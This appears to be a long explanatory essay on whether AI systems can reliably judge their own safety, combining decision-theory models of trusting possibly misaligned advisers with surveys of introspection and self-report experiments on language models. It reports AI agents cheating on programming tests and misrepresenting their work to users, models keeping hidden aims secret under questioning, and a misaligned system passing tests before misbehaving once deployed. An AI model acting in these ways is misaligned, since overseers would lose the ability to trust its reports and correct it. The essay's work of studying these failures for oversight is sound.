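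Underrating its skill by 1 point would do less harm. The system would overestimate the lines and drive them too hard, which would lower its scores and offset part of the amount by which they exceeded what it expected. Its estimate of the lines would end up 0.83 points too high, and it would lose 0.17 points a day. Heidhues and his co-authors found that, in a broad class of cases, learning makes overconfidence steadily more harmful, while the damage from underconfidence is self-limiting.

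An AI that overrates its own reliability could make the same mistake by attributing each accident to a bad sensor or a careless operator. More accident reports will not correct it. A separate measurement of the lines might, because the system could no longer attribute its low scores to their condition, but only if it gives some probability to its skill being lower than it had estimated.

Fixing one fault may not help while another remains. Roel and Staab (2021), in *The benefits of being misinformed*, analysed decision-makers who hold wrong beliefs, misperceive evidence, or both. In their model, each mistake is harmful alone, but decision-makers who are unaware of their mistakes can do better with both than with only one.

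In their medical example, a patient may have caught an infection. Acting correctly at once, by treating an infection or skipping treatment when healthy, is worth 5. Testing first and then acting correctly is worth 4, and acting wrongly is worth 0. The test is right 75% of the time, the chance of infection is 55%, and the patient unknowingly misreads 40% of test results, whether positive or negative. A patient who knows the 55% figure expects 3 from testing and 2.75 from immediate treatment, so they take the test. But with the misreading, they act correctly only 55% of the time and get 2.2 on average. A patient who wrongly put the chance at 65% would have gone straight to treatment and averaged 2.75. Engineers who corrected the grid system's beliefs about storms but not its misreading of the logs could likewise make its decisions worse.

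### Choosing badly with complete information

Someone with correct beliefs can still choose badly by making mistakes in acting on them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) models a person who picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's expected value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. This person rarely picks a worse option when one is far better than the rest, but often does when the options are close in value.

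In their example, a user has to run a command with one of two flags, which are settings that change what the command does. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. An AI assistant that shares the user's aims can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which names the right flag but not its value. A user who sees only the summary values the right flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

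| What the user reads | Chance of picking the wrong flag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, when the right flag is worth 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the right flag is worth 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, both cases together | 13.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The manual is more informative than the summary in Blackwell's sense, since anyone who has the manual could write the summary. Yet it leads to more than seven times as many errors. The loss in payoff is under 2%, because nearly all the extra errors occur when little is at stake. A safety verdict with 400 pages of detail might harm its readers in this way, but only if the details leave the right decision unchanged. A careful reader needs any detail that could reverse the decision.

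The summary's advantage also depends on how careless the user is. With β = 0.1, the user chooses almost at random, and the manual is worth 2.60 while the summary is worth 2.39. The manual is worth more because a user this careless gains more from the strong warning when 7 is at stake than they lose from the weak warning when only 1 is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a person picks one of five products. The person knows one part of each product's value, and the assistant knows the other part for two of the products. The assistant can't give advice, but it can hide products. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the person. With a more reliable person, hiding so many wasted what the person knew. When the assistant had no information of its own, each additional product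 it hid lowered the payoff.

Hiding something can even add information. In another of their examples, a user wants to install one of ten versions of a program. The user sees which versions are available, and the assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions from the list and the user knows it does this, the user learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that when a person and an assistant have the same aims and the person plays the best strategy, there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere with what the person observes.

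These results assume that the assistant is aimed at serving the user's interests. If the grid system summarizes its own safety record, the engineers would have to trust the system to benefit from the summary's brevity. They could instead have somebody else write the summary and keep the full record available for checking.

### What feedback and context do for language models

*Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether language models can predict their own success on a task, and whether experience of failure helps them decide which tasks to attempt when failure carries a penalty. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would pass and which they would fail. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, but others did not. On long tasks with many steps,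 several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, even though they could see more of their own work.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, like those of the grid system that overrated its plans and bypassed its overseer. Teaching such a model better decision rules would therefore help little. Its developers have to correct its estimates, and feedback on failures improved those estimates for only some of the models.

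Extra context can help or mislead a model that judges other models' answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare answers to maths questions. GPT-4 could solve such problems on its own, but the answers it was shown misled it, and it accepted a wrong one in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to work out its own solution before judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and was then given that solution as a reference.

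GPT-4 is an old model and 20 trials are few, but the comparison is instructive because GPT-4 wrote the reference solution itself, without outside information and before a wrong answer could influence it. Khullar and colleagues found something similar in their experiment on self-attribution bias, where models judged their own patches more accurately in a new conversation, with less context.

The quality of the added material matters too. In *No Free Labels* (2025), a small judge with high-quality reference answers agreed with human graders better than GPT-4o did with model-generated references. A judge that relies fully on a poor reference may do worse than one with no reference.

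### When information cures bias

For an evaluator like Rabin and Schrag's, the condition for a cure is simple. The contrary signals that it reads correctly have to make up more than half of all the signals it gets, which means that

θ(1 − q) > 0.5

This condition does not depend on the number of signals. Engineers can meet it by finding signals that are right more often or by making signals harder to misread. If signals are right 60% of the time, the evaluator must misread fewer than one in six contrary signals to recover. That limit rises to four in nine if signals are right 90% of the time. A few decisive tests therefore help a biased evaluator more than another year of vague logs. Writing down before each test which results would count against safety also helps, because people misread ambiguous evidence far more than clear-cut results such as answers to multiple-choice questions.

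Engineers can estimate the misreading rate by giving the evaluator results whose meaning they already know. For example, if they first lead it to believe that a system is safe, then show it 40 results that point the other way, and it reports 12 as favourable, its misreading rate is about 30%. More signals of 60% accuracy could then make its judgments worse, and the engineers would need signals that are right at least 72% of the time. The estimate applies only to results like those in the test, so the test results should resemble the ones the evaluator will see in use.

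Better signals cannot help with a fault that the evaluator has ruled out in advance. The engineers need to check that the evaluator's model gives the fault some probability, and that at least one available observation would be more likely with the fault than without it. For the overconfident system, they need to measure the power lines separately. The self-test prints "normal" with or without the fault, so they need to trip a breaker on purpose and see whether the power stops.

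If an evaluator, such as a grid system that disregards hospitals, reasons well but has the wrong goals, none of these measures changes those goals.

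## Whether more information helps when the evaluator's aims may differ

A system whose aims differ from the engineers' can read every log correctly and use what it learns for its own ends. Suppose the grid system must choose among a thousand repair plans for the crews to carry out. If its aim is reliable power for everyone, a year of accident records will help it choose plans that work. If its aim is to make the engineers depend on it, the same records will help it choose plans that fail. Clearer logs help an evaluator that misreads them, but they would make a system with the second aim better at choosing plans that fail. Blackwell's theorem still applies, but the decision-maker that benefits from better information is now the system, and the engineers may be worse off.

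*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from ordinary prediction error. Richer inputs usually improve a prediction program unless they cause a statistical problem such as overfitting, where the program learns chance patterns in its data. A misaligned AI, however, can use accurate predictions to pursue the wrong goal. It may do so without malice, for example by pursuing a measurable stand-in for what its designer wanted.

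### Limiting what the AI can find out

Fudenberg and Liang asked how much information a designer should give an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. Their example is medical treatment, but the model fits any decision to approve or reject cases. Approving a good case is worth +1, approving a bad one −1, and rejecting a case 0. The designer knows from past data what share of each group of cases is good, but only the AI knows how further details, such as a scan or a genetic marker, relate to the outcome.

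The designer can limit how informative the AI's inputs are by setting a lower and an upper bound on the chance that a case is good given what the AI sees. Bounds of 0 and 1 allow the inputs to reveal everything, while bounds equal to the group's average mean they reveal nothing. The designer can also fix the share of each group that the AI must approve and let it choose which cases. People can check an approval rate even when they can't check individual decisions.

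Each design has a best-case payoff, in which the AI is aligned and the facts are as helpful as the bounds allow, and a worst-case payoff, in which the AI wants the opposite of what the designer wants and the facts are as harmful as possible. With a weight η between 0 and 1 on the worst case, the designer maximises

η × worst-case payoff + (1 − η) × best-case payoff

Suppose half of all repair plans are good and the system must approve half. Each approved plan scores 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. With full information, an aligned system approves the good half and averages 0.5 per plan, counting both approved and rejected plans, while a misaligned one approves the bad half and averages −0.5. If the inputs only sort the plans into two halves, one 70% good and the other 30% good, an aligned system approves the better half and averages 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, while a misaligned one approves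 the worse half and averages −0.2. With no information, both average 0.

In all three cases, the possible gain equals the possible loss. Weakening the inputs this way shrinks both equally, so it doesn't improve the trade-off. An engineer should give the system full inputs if they put less than half the weight on the worst case, and none if they put more than half on it.

Approval rates have a similar limitation. Fudenberg and Liang proved that if the inputs are unrestricted, any change in the approval rates that raises the best-case payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount. The rates still limit the total damage. In a group where 10% of cases are good, a misaligned AI with no limit on approvals would approve all the bad cases, for a payoff of −0.9. If it may approve only 10% of cases, the payoff can be no lower than −0.1.

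In an earlier version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) had the AI report probabilities and let the designer act on them. In one example, 40% of patients need a treatment, and they are exactly the patients with a certain attribute. A misaligned AI reports that none of the patients with the attribute need it and that two thirds of the others do. The designer can't detect the lie, because two thirds of 60% matches the known average of 40%, and so treats the 60% who don't need it. Fixing the treatment rate at 40% would have prevented a third of these unnecessary treatments.

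### Restricting information in one direction

The engineers can do better by limiting only how unfavorable the inputs can be. Suppose they let the inputs show that a plan is certain to work, but never that its chance of working is below 30%, and also lower the approval rate from 1/2 to 2/7. In the most informative case, the inputs show that 2/7 of the plans are certain to work and that the rest have a 30% chance each.

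| What the inputs may reveal | Share approved | Aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1/2 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Chances of 30% to 70% | 1/2 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chances of 30% to 100% | 2/7 | +0.29 | −0.11 |

The possible gain is now two and a half times the possible loss, and both figures are better than with the 70/30 inputs. This improvement depends on the lower approval rate. If the engineers still required the system to approve half the plans, and the rejected half had to be at least 30% good, the approved half could be at most 70% good, and the figures would return to +0.20 and −0.20.

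The asymmetry arises because the AI can approve only a limited number of plans. An aligned AI needs to find the good ones and gains little from knowing which of the rest are hopeless. A misaligned AI does benefit from knowing this, because approving a hopeless plan does the most damage. When most plans are good, the designer would approve them all without the AI, so the AI's job is to choose which to reject. The designer should then allow evidence that a plan is certainly bad and limit evidence that it is certainly good, because a misaligned AI would reject the plans it knew were good.

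In the paper's example, 4/9 of patients benefit from a treatment and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. With unrestricted inputs, treating 4/9 of patients gives a weighted payoff of −1/9, and no other rate makes it positive, so the designer would do better to ignore the AI. But if the inputs can never put a patient's chance of benefiting below 1/3, and the AI treats only 1/6 of patients, the best case is +1/6 and the worst is −1/18. The weighted payoff is then +1/36, small but better than ignoring the AI.

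### Where to rely on the AI first

Fudenberg and Liang's other main result is that a designer should rely on the AI first in the groups where the designer is least sure what to do. When gains and losses are equal, these are the groups in which close to half the cases are good. The paper describes three age groups, and its formula gives the following limits.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Use the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
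|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 |

This is because the lower bound on a patient's chance of benefiting can't be higher than the group's average. Among the over-75s, even the strictest bound lets the AI treat patients with a 90% chance of being harmed, for an average loss of 0.8 per treatment. In the youngest group, the designer can raise the bound to 44%, which reduces the average loss to about 0.11. For the middle group, the same reasoning applies to the patients the AI leaves untreated.

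If a bad approval loses 5 and a good one gains 1, approving a case is worthwhile only if it is at least 5/6 likely to be good. The designer is then least sure whether to approve when that probability is near 5/6 instead of 1/2, and Fudenberg and Liang measure each group's distance from 5/6 on an adjusted scale.

The model allows only complete alignment or complete opposition, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for later work. The grid system that disregards hospitals is partially aligned. It shares the engineers' interest in delivering power, so the worst case probably overstates the harm it would do when choosing among ordinary repair plans.

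### Limiting the effect of advice

The engineers could also give the AI all its inputs and limit how much its answer can influence them. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models an adviser that reports its belief truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise send any message. The decision-maker chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff, assuming that an untruthful adviser does as much damage as it can.

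They proved that the best rule is to take a report at face value if it falls within a "trust region" and to treat any other report as if it were the closest one on the region's edge. In their medical example, a doctor and an AI have separate evidence on whether a patient is sick, and the doctor decides whether to order more tests. When the two mistakes are equally bad, their formula gives these regions.

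| Chance that the AI is truthful | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI is 75% likely to be truthful and reports a 99% chance of sickness, the doctor should treat the report as if it said 64%. The doctor will then order tests unless their own evidence puts the chance of sickness below 36%. If the doctor reacted more strongly to extreme reports, an untruthful AI would send them. A truthful AI rarely has evidence that strong in this example, so an extreme report is also a reason to suspect the AI.

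A cap like this is useful only when the decision-maker can adjust its response by degrees or has other evidence to combine with the report. For a yes-or-no choice with no other evidence, Dworczak and Smolin found that the best rule is nearly always to follow the adviser completely or ignore it. Suppose an independent adviser knows whether the grid system is safe, while the engineers think it is 70% likely to be safe. They gain 1 from running a safe system and lose 5 from running an unsafe one. Following a truthful adviser gains them 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average, while following one that always says the opposite of the truth loses them 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. They should therefore follow the advice only if the adviser is truthful with probability above 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. If running an unsafe system loses them 100 instead of 5, this threshold rises to about 98%.

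When a question has more possible answers, advice can be worth following with much less trust in the adviser. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a game in which one of N doors hides a prize and only the adviser knows which. Following the advice is better than guessing at random if the adviser is friendly with probability above 1/N. With ten doors, a random guess wins 10% of the time, so an adviser with an 11% chance of being friendly is worth following. This is consistent with Dworczak and Smolin's general result, which puts the necessary probability between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. Engineers who know that one of ten substations has a fault may therefore learn more by asking which one than by asking whether a particular substation is sound.

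### When the AI judges itself

Fudenberg and Liang's approval rate works because a misaligned AI has to choose among many cases, some good and some bad. An AI judging itself has only one case to decide. Making a thousand copies doesn't help, because the copies share their code and are either all safe or all unsafe. If the engineers order the system to approve 500 of them, it makes no difference which 500 it picks. The designer in their model also knows from experience what share of cases is good, and no such record exists for a new kind of AI.

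Restricting the system's inputs doesn't help much either. A misaligned AI needs information to find the worst repair plans, but it can answer "yes" about itself without any. Less complete records therefore make only honest systems' answers less reliable, while a lying system answers "yes" as often as before. If such records made an unsafe system with an independent fault answer "yes" with probability 0.6 instead of the earlier 0.3, the probability that a system is safe after it answers "yes" would fall from 0.88 to 0.79.

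Besides blinding the system, the engineers can hide from it which records they plan to check, so that it can't easily fit its explanations to those records.

Dworczak and Smolin's rule assumes that an adviser's truthfulness is independent of the facts it reports, and self-assessment violates this assumption. Suppose every safe grid system answers truthfully and every unsafe one lies. The system is then truthful with probability 70%, just above the 68% limit. If the engineers applied the rule, they would follow the system's advice and expect an average payoff of at least 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.04. But every system would say "yes", because the safe ones tell the truth and the unsafe ones lie, so the engineers would run them all and lose 0.8 on average.

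A system that wants to appear safe on every point resembles the AI in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026). In their model, a person answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and an AI that knows the answers wants the person to say "yes" as often as possible. The AI commits in advance to a rule for what it reveals. They proved that its help can raise the person's expected number of correct answers by at most 50%. Engineers who would classify 12 of 20 components correctly without help could therefore expect at most 18 with it. The AI's help adds nothing if the answers are statistically independent or if there is only one question, such as "Are you safe?"

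*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trusting an AI with every decision from trusting it with some. It proves that anyone who would rather leave every decision to the AI would, on learning its beliefs and values, agree with its preferences between the available acts. But leaving one kind of decision to an AI can be reasonable even when its values differ considerably from the person's, if it is accurate enough.

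Connecting the grid system permanently comes close to trusting it with every decision. Asking it to rank repair plans is a much narrower use, so a good record there doesn't settle whether to connect it. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable AI also has options that people lack and may create situations that people would never have faced. For example, once connected, the grid system could make agreements with other automated systems, and its record on repair plans would be little help in predicting how it would handle those agreements.

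### The cost of restriction

Restricting the inputs protects against the worst case but lowers the payoff when the system is trustworthy. In the repair example, an aligned system yields a payoff of 0.50 per plan with full information but only 0.29 with the one-sided inputs. With a weight of 0.1 on the worst case, the overall payoff is 0.40 with full information and about 0.25 with the one-sided inputs. By Fudenberg and Liang's formula, if half the cases are good, a designer should start restricting the inputs only when the weight on the worst case exceeds 0.25. This weight differs from the probability that the AI is misaligned because the worst case also assumes the most harmful facts.

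Restricting the AI's information can also make it harder for the engineers to learn whether it is aligned. With full information, all of an aligned system's approved plans succeed and all of a misaligned system's fail, so one outcome would be enough to tell. With the 70/30 inputs, each success multiplies the odds of alignment by only 7/3, and the engineers would need six more successes than failures to raise those odds a hundredfold. With no information, the engineers learn nothing about alignment from the outcomes. The one-sided inputs are more useful because, in their most informative case, a single failure would show that the system is misaligned. Fudenberg and Liang's model ends after one round of decisions, so it doesn't count the value of what the designer learns. They suggest extending it to cases where the designer sees the outcomes over time. A misaligned system that expected this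 could choose good plans at first to gain trust.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analysed a way to find out whether an AI is misaligned before deploying it. The engineers run tests that look exactly like the real task and reset the AI's memory after each one. If a misaligned AI could recognise the tests, it would behave well in them and badly afterwards, so passing would not be evidence that it was aligned. If it can't tell the tests from the real task, it has to behave the same way in both, or at random with the same probabilities.

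Suppose the engineers deploy only a system that behaves well in all of five tests. A misaligned system gains 1 if it behaves badly once deployed, loses 1 if it behaves well, and gets 0 if they never deploy it. If it behaves well with probability q each time, its expected payoff is

q⁵ × (1 − 2q)

This is highest when q = 5/12, and the system then passes all five tests only about 1.3% of the time. An aligned system always passes. If the engineers began 70% sure that the system was aligned, five passes would make them more than 99% sure.

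Chen and colleagues showed that tests can still identify misaligned systems when the AI gets imperfect clues about whether a task is real, as long as the engineers run enough tests and commit to their deployment rule in advance. But their model has only one real decision, whereas the grid system would run for years and could behave well for months until it was sure the power lines were real.

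## What current models can report about themselves

A self-assessment can fail because the system has no access to the fact that makes it unsafe, or because it has access and doesn't report it. Suppose an unsafe grid system can detect its fault 80% of the time and reports what it detects in 70% of those cases. It then reports the fault 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time and answers "yes, I am safe" the other 44%. Training it to report everything it detects would reduce the false assurances to 20%, but no further, because in the remaining cases it doesn't detect the fault. In experiments with language models, the evidence of access is patchy, while the evidence that training improves reporting is clearer.

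### Testing for introspection

A model that describes itself as a neural network is right, but it could have learned this from its training data, and the engineers already knew it. Introspection is self-knowledge that an outside observer of the same inputs and outputs would lack, an advantage philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people know directly in themselves but have to infer in others from behaviour or expression. If the grid system has no privileged access, the engineers could learn as much by giving its records to another model.

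One way to test a model's self-knowledge is to compare how well the model and an outsider predict the model's behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate. When the researchers changed the behaviour of a model trained to predict itself, its predictions changed too.

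*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out another possible explanation: two models trained on different data may each predict themselves better simply because they differ, even if neither introspects. The paper compared the probabilities that models assign to sentences with their answers to questions about those sentences, such as whether they are grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

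In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models also failed to tell whether a text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They did no better than a random baseline, and no better on their own text than on another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

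### Concepts planted in a model's activations

Researchers can also plant a concept inside a model and ask whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each of 50 words, he recorded the activations when the model was about to discuss that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to answer yes, name the concept, and detect the injection before writing the word, so that it could not infer the answer from its own text.

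Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. The models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence that there hadn't been one. The model sometimes denied noticing anything even though the injection plainly affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no unusual thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

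In a related test of responsibility, Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier activations, which is a form of access. But the model claimed an intention it had never had, so an answer can be based on a model's internal state and still be false.

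*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of open models by researchers including some at Anthropic, found the same ability and traced how it arises. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The study also suggests that a model may have access to more than it reports. When the researchers removed an internal pattern linked to refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half of all trials contain an injection, a denial lowers the probability of one from 50% to 47% when it comes from the ordinary model, and to 28% when it comes from the altered model.

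What the models detect is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something was wrong without being able to name the concept, and that they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models' answers can carry some information about the concept. Researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the text was the same with or without the injection. When models then chose among nine concepts, their choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right one. Perfect choices would carry about 3.17 bits if all nine concepts were equally likely.

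In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had both passed a version of the original test, but they often reported these prompts as injections. Even when they could choose between "injection", "manipulated text" and "neither", they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues concluded that the models may detect only that something is unusual. A program could do the same by raising an alarm whenever some internal number exceeds a limit, without representing its own state.

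Engineers could still use such an alarm to detect tampering while the grid system is running, where a detection rate of 20% with almost no false alarms would be worth having. It would be much less useful against a fault from training. The system has disregarded hospitals ever since its training ended, so that is its normal state, and a detector of unusual states would not flag it.

### Habits learned in training

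Experiments on trained habits come closer to the hospital case. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe habits they had picked up from examples, even though nothing in the training had described them. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of Betley's tests on open models. They trained one model to prefer risky bets to safe ones, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a user into saying a secret word. They then asked the models, for example, whether they preferred risk or safety, how secure their code was, or which word they wanted the user to say.

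After full-scale training, all of the risk-taking model's answers matched its habit, as did 82% of the insecure coder's. In the word game, 72% of answers matched for one secret word and 68% for another. A much smaller adjustment to a single layer of the network gave similar results for risk-taking and insecure coding, and somewhat lower percentages for the word game.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that they could produce nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations. This suggests that whatever pushes the model towards risky bets also pushes it towards the word "risk" when someone asks about its preferences. The answer would then be accurate because it shares a cause with the habit, without the model having examined the habit. Engineers could still use such answers, but the patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, so a model's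 accurate report on one habit is no reason to trust its report on another.

A model's self-reports can also change when its behavior changes broadly. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) induced this in GPT-4.1 and then reversed it with further training. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions rated themselves.

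This result depends on comparing versions of one model, which a developer can also do. If the grid system rates itself 2 out of 10 for harmfulness, the engineers can't tell much from that number alone. But if its rating rises from 1 to 5 after the latest round of training, they have a reason to examine that round. The comparison would miss a fault that was present from the start or that training taught the system to conceal.

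### What models predict and what they do

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test of access. They used nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as giving in to pressure, lying and breaking company policy, to measure how often each of 12 models misbehaved or succeeded in different situations. They then asked the models to predict these rates. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and treated each school or university subject as a separate situation.

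The score for each set of predictions was its correlation with the measured rates. The correlation is 1 if predictions and rates rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's conduct |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
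| Another model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured conduct of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. A model's answers about itself correlated only slightly better with its own behavior (0.27) than with other models' behavior (0.25). Blandfort and Pawar concluded that the models apply to themselves a general theory of how AI assistants behave, which they probably learned from text about AI assistants.

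The models' failure to predict their own behavior would mean little if they all behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive behavior to predict. This was nearly the case on the test of factual ability, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models. On some tests that simulate customer service, the share was as high as 97%, and the models still did not predict their own behavior well.

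The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was a more flattering answer. On the tests where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore advise developers not to take "I would not" as reassurance. They recommend asking about AI agents in general or, better, measuring a similar model. The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not measurably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. The estimated gain was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

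These results don't necessarily contradict the experiments on trained habits, because the questions were different. Those experiments asked a model trained to take risks whether it takes risks, which it could answer in one word. Blandfort and Pawar asked how a tendency varies from one situation to another. Similarly, the grid system might report that it gives output a high priority but not that it will cut off a hospital during a cold spell.

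Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation similar to Yudkowsky's example of a thermostat, which holds a temperature that appears nowhere in its code. A model's answer to one particular question depends on a single computation, so the model may be able to detect something about that answer. But how often it gives in to pressure across a hundred conversations depends on its whole policy, and that information isn't contained in any single computation.

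Developers could try to teach a model such facts. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own conduct. Their predictions improved for the kind of question they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the models' conduct, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Engineers who taught the grid system its own failure rates would therefore have to measure the rates again afterwards.

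### What agents tell users after cheating

A model reporting what it has just done has better evidence than a model predicting what it would do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed a test without meeting the specification. In 97% of them, the agent noted in its written reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. In 34%, it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

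The agents' reports to the user were much less complete. The table gives the figures for two of the models.

| In episodes where the agent cheated | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the conflict | 88% | 99% |
| Told the user at least part of it | 61% | 60% |
| Explained the conflict clearly | 18% | 36% |
| Misrepresented the code | 15% | 14% |
| Knew and did not disclose | 31% | 19% |

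GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the conflict in 91 episodes and did not tell the user about it in 32 of them (35%). Lack of access explains few of its omissions. It might have left out the conflict to conceal it, or because the user seemed to want a short summary. The 15% of episodes in which it misrepresented the code are harder to excuse. In either case, the engineers would have learned more from the agent's reasoning than from its report.

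### Rewarding a separate confession

Ordinary training can encourage such omissions, since a model could lose its reward by admitting a fault that the grader missed. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed "confessions" to avoid this problem. The model first answers as usual and receives a reward for the answer. In response to a fixed prompt, it then reports how far the answer complied with each instruction and where the model is uncertain. A grader rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

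In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), four of the OpenAI researchers compare a confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained by misbehaving. They expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. But if the honesty grader also can't detect a fault, it will reward a convincing denial, and training will teach the model to write one.

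OpenAI tested confession training on a model that learned to fool a weak grader about how many words its lines contained. The model deceived the grader more often as training went on, but by the end it confessed to practically every miscount. A researcher who blogs as abhishuoza tried to reproduce this with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had to write five sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words each and print each sentence's word count after it. Before confession training, it printed the requested number regardless of the real count in 95% of cases, and only 5% of its answers met the requirements. Over 100 training steps, compliance rose only to 10%, but the confessions became more honest.

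abhishuoza then put the trained model under pressure not to confess. Telling it that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failures would count against its score, did not make its confessions less honest. An explicit order always to claim full compliance did, and honest confessions of a failure fell to about 3%. Anyone who can write the system's standing instructions could therefore switch its honesty off.

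The confessions mostly missed faults that the model had not noticed. Joglekar and colleagues attributed most of the false confessions to confusion and few to concealment. When abhishuoza made models number every word before confessing, most of the errors disappeared. We would expect this if the models hadn't counted the words, but he points out that a model also learns from the instruction that the reviewer knows how to check. A stronger model might confess for that reason alone.

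If the models concealed little to begin with, these experiments can't show much about whether confession training stops concealment. Some of the improvement may come from more thorough checking, which is useful but would not help with a system that checks carefully and then lies.

### Admitting a hidden aim

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested models that had been told to lie. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task, such as booking flights or tutoring a student, and a hidden aim, such as sharing the user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep the aim secret. After 20 to 150 turns of work, an interrogator asked the model whether it had hidden goals. The ordinary model always denied having any.

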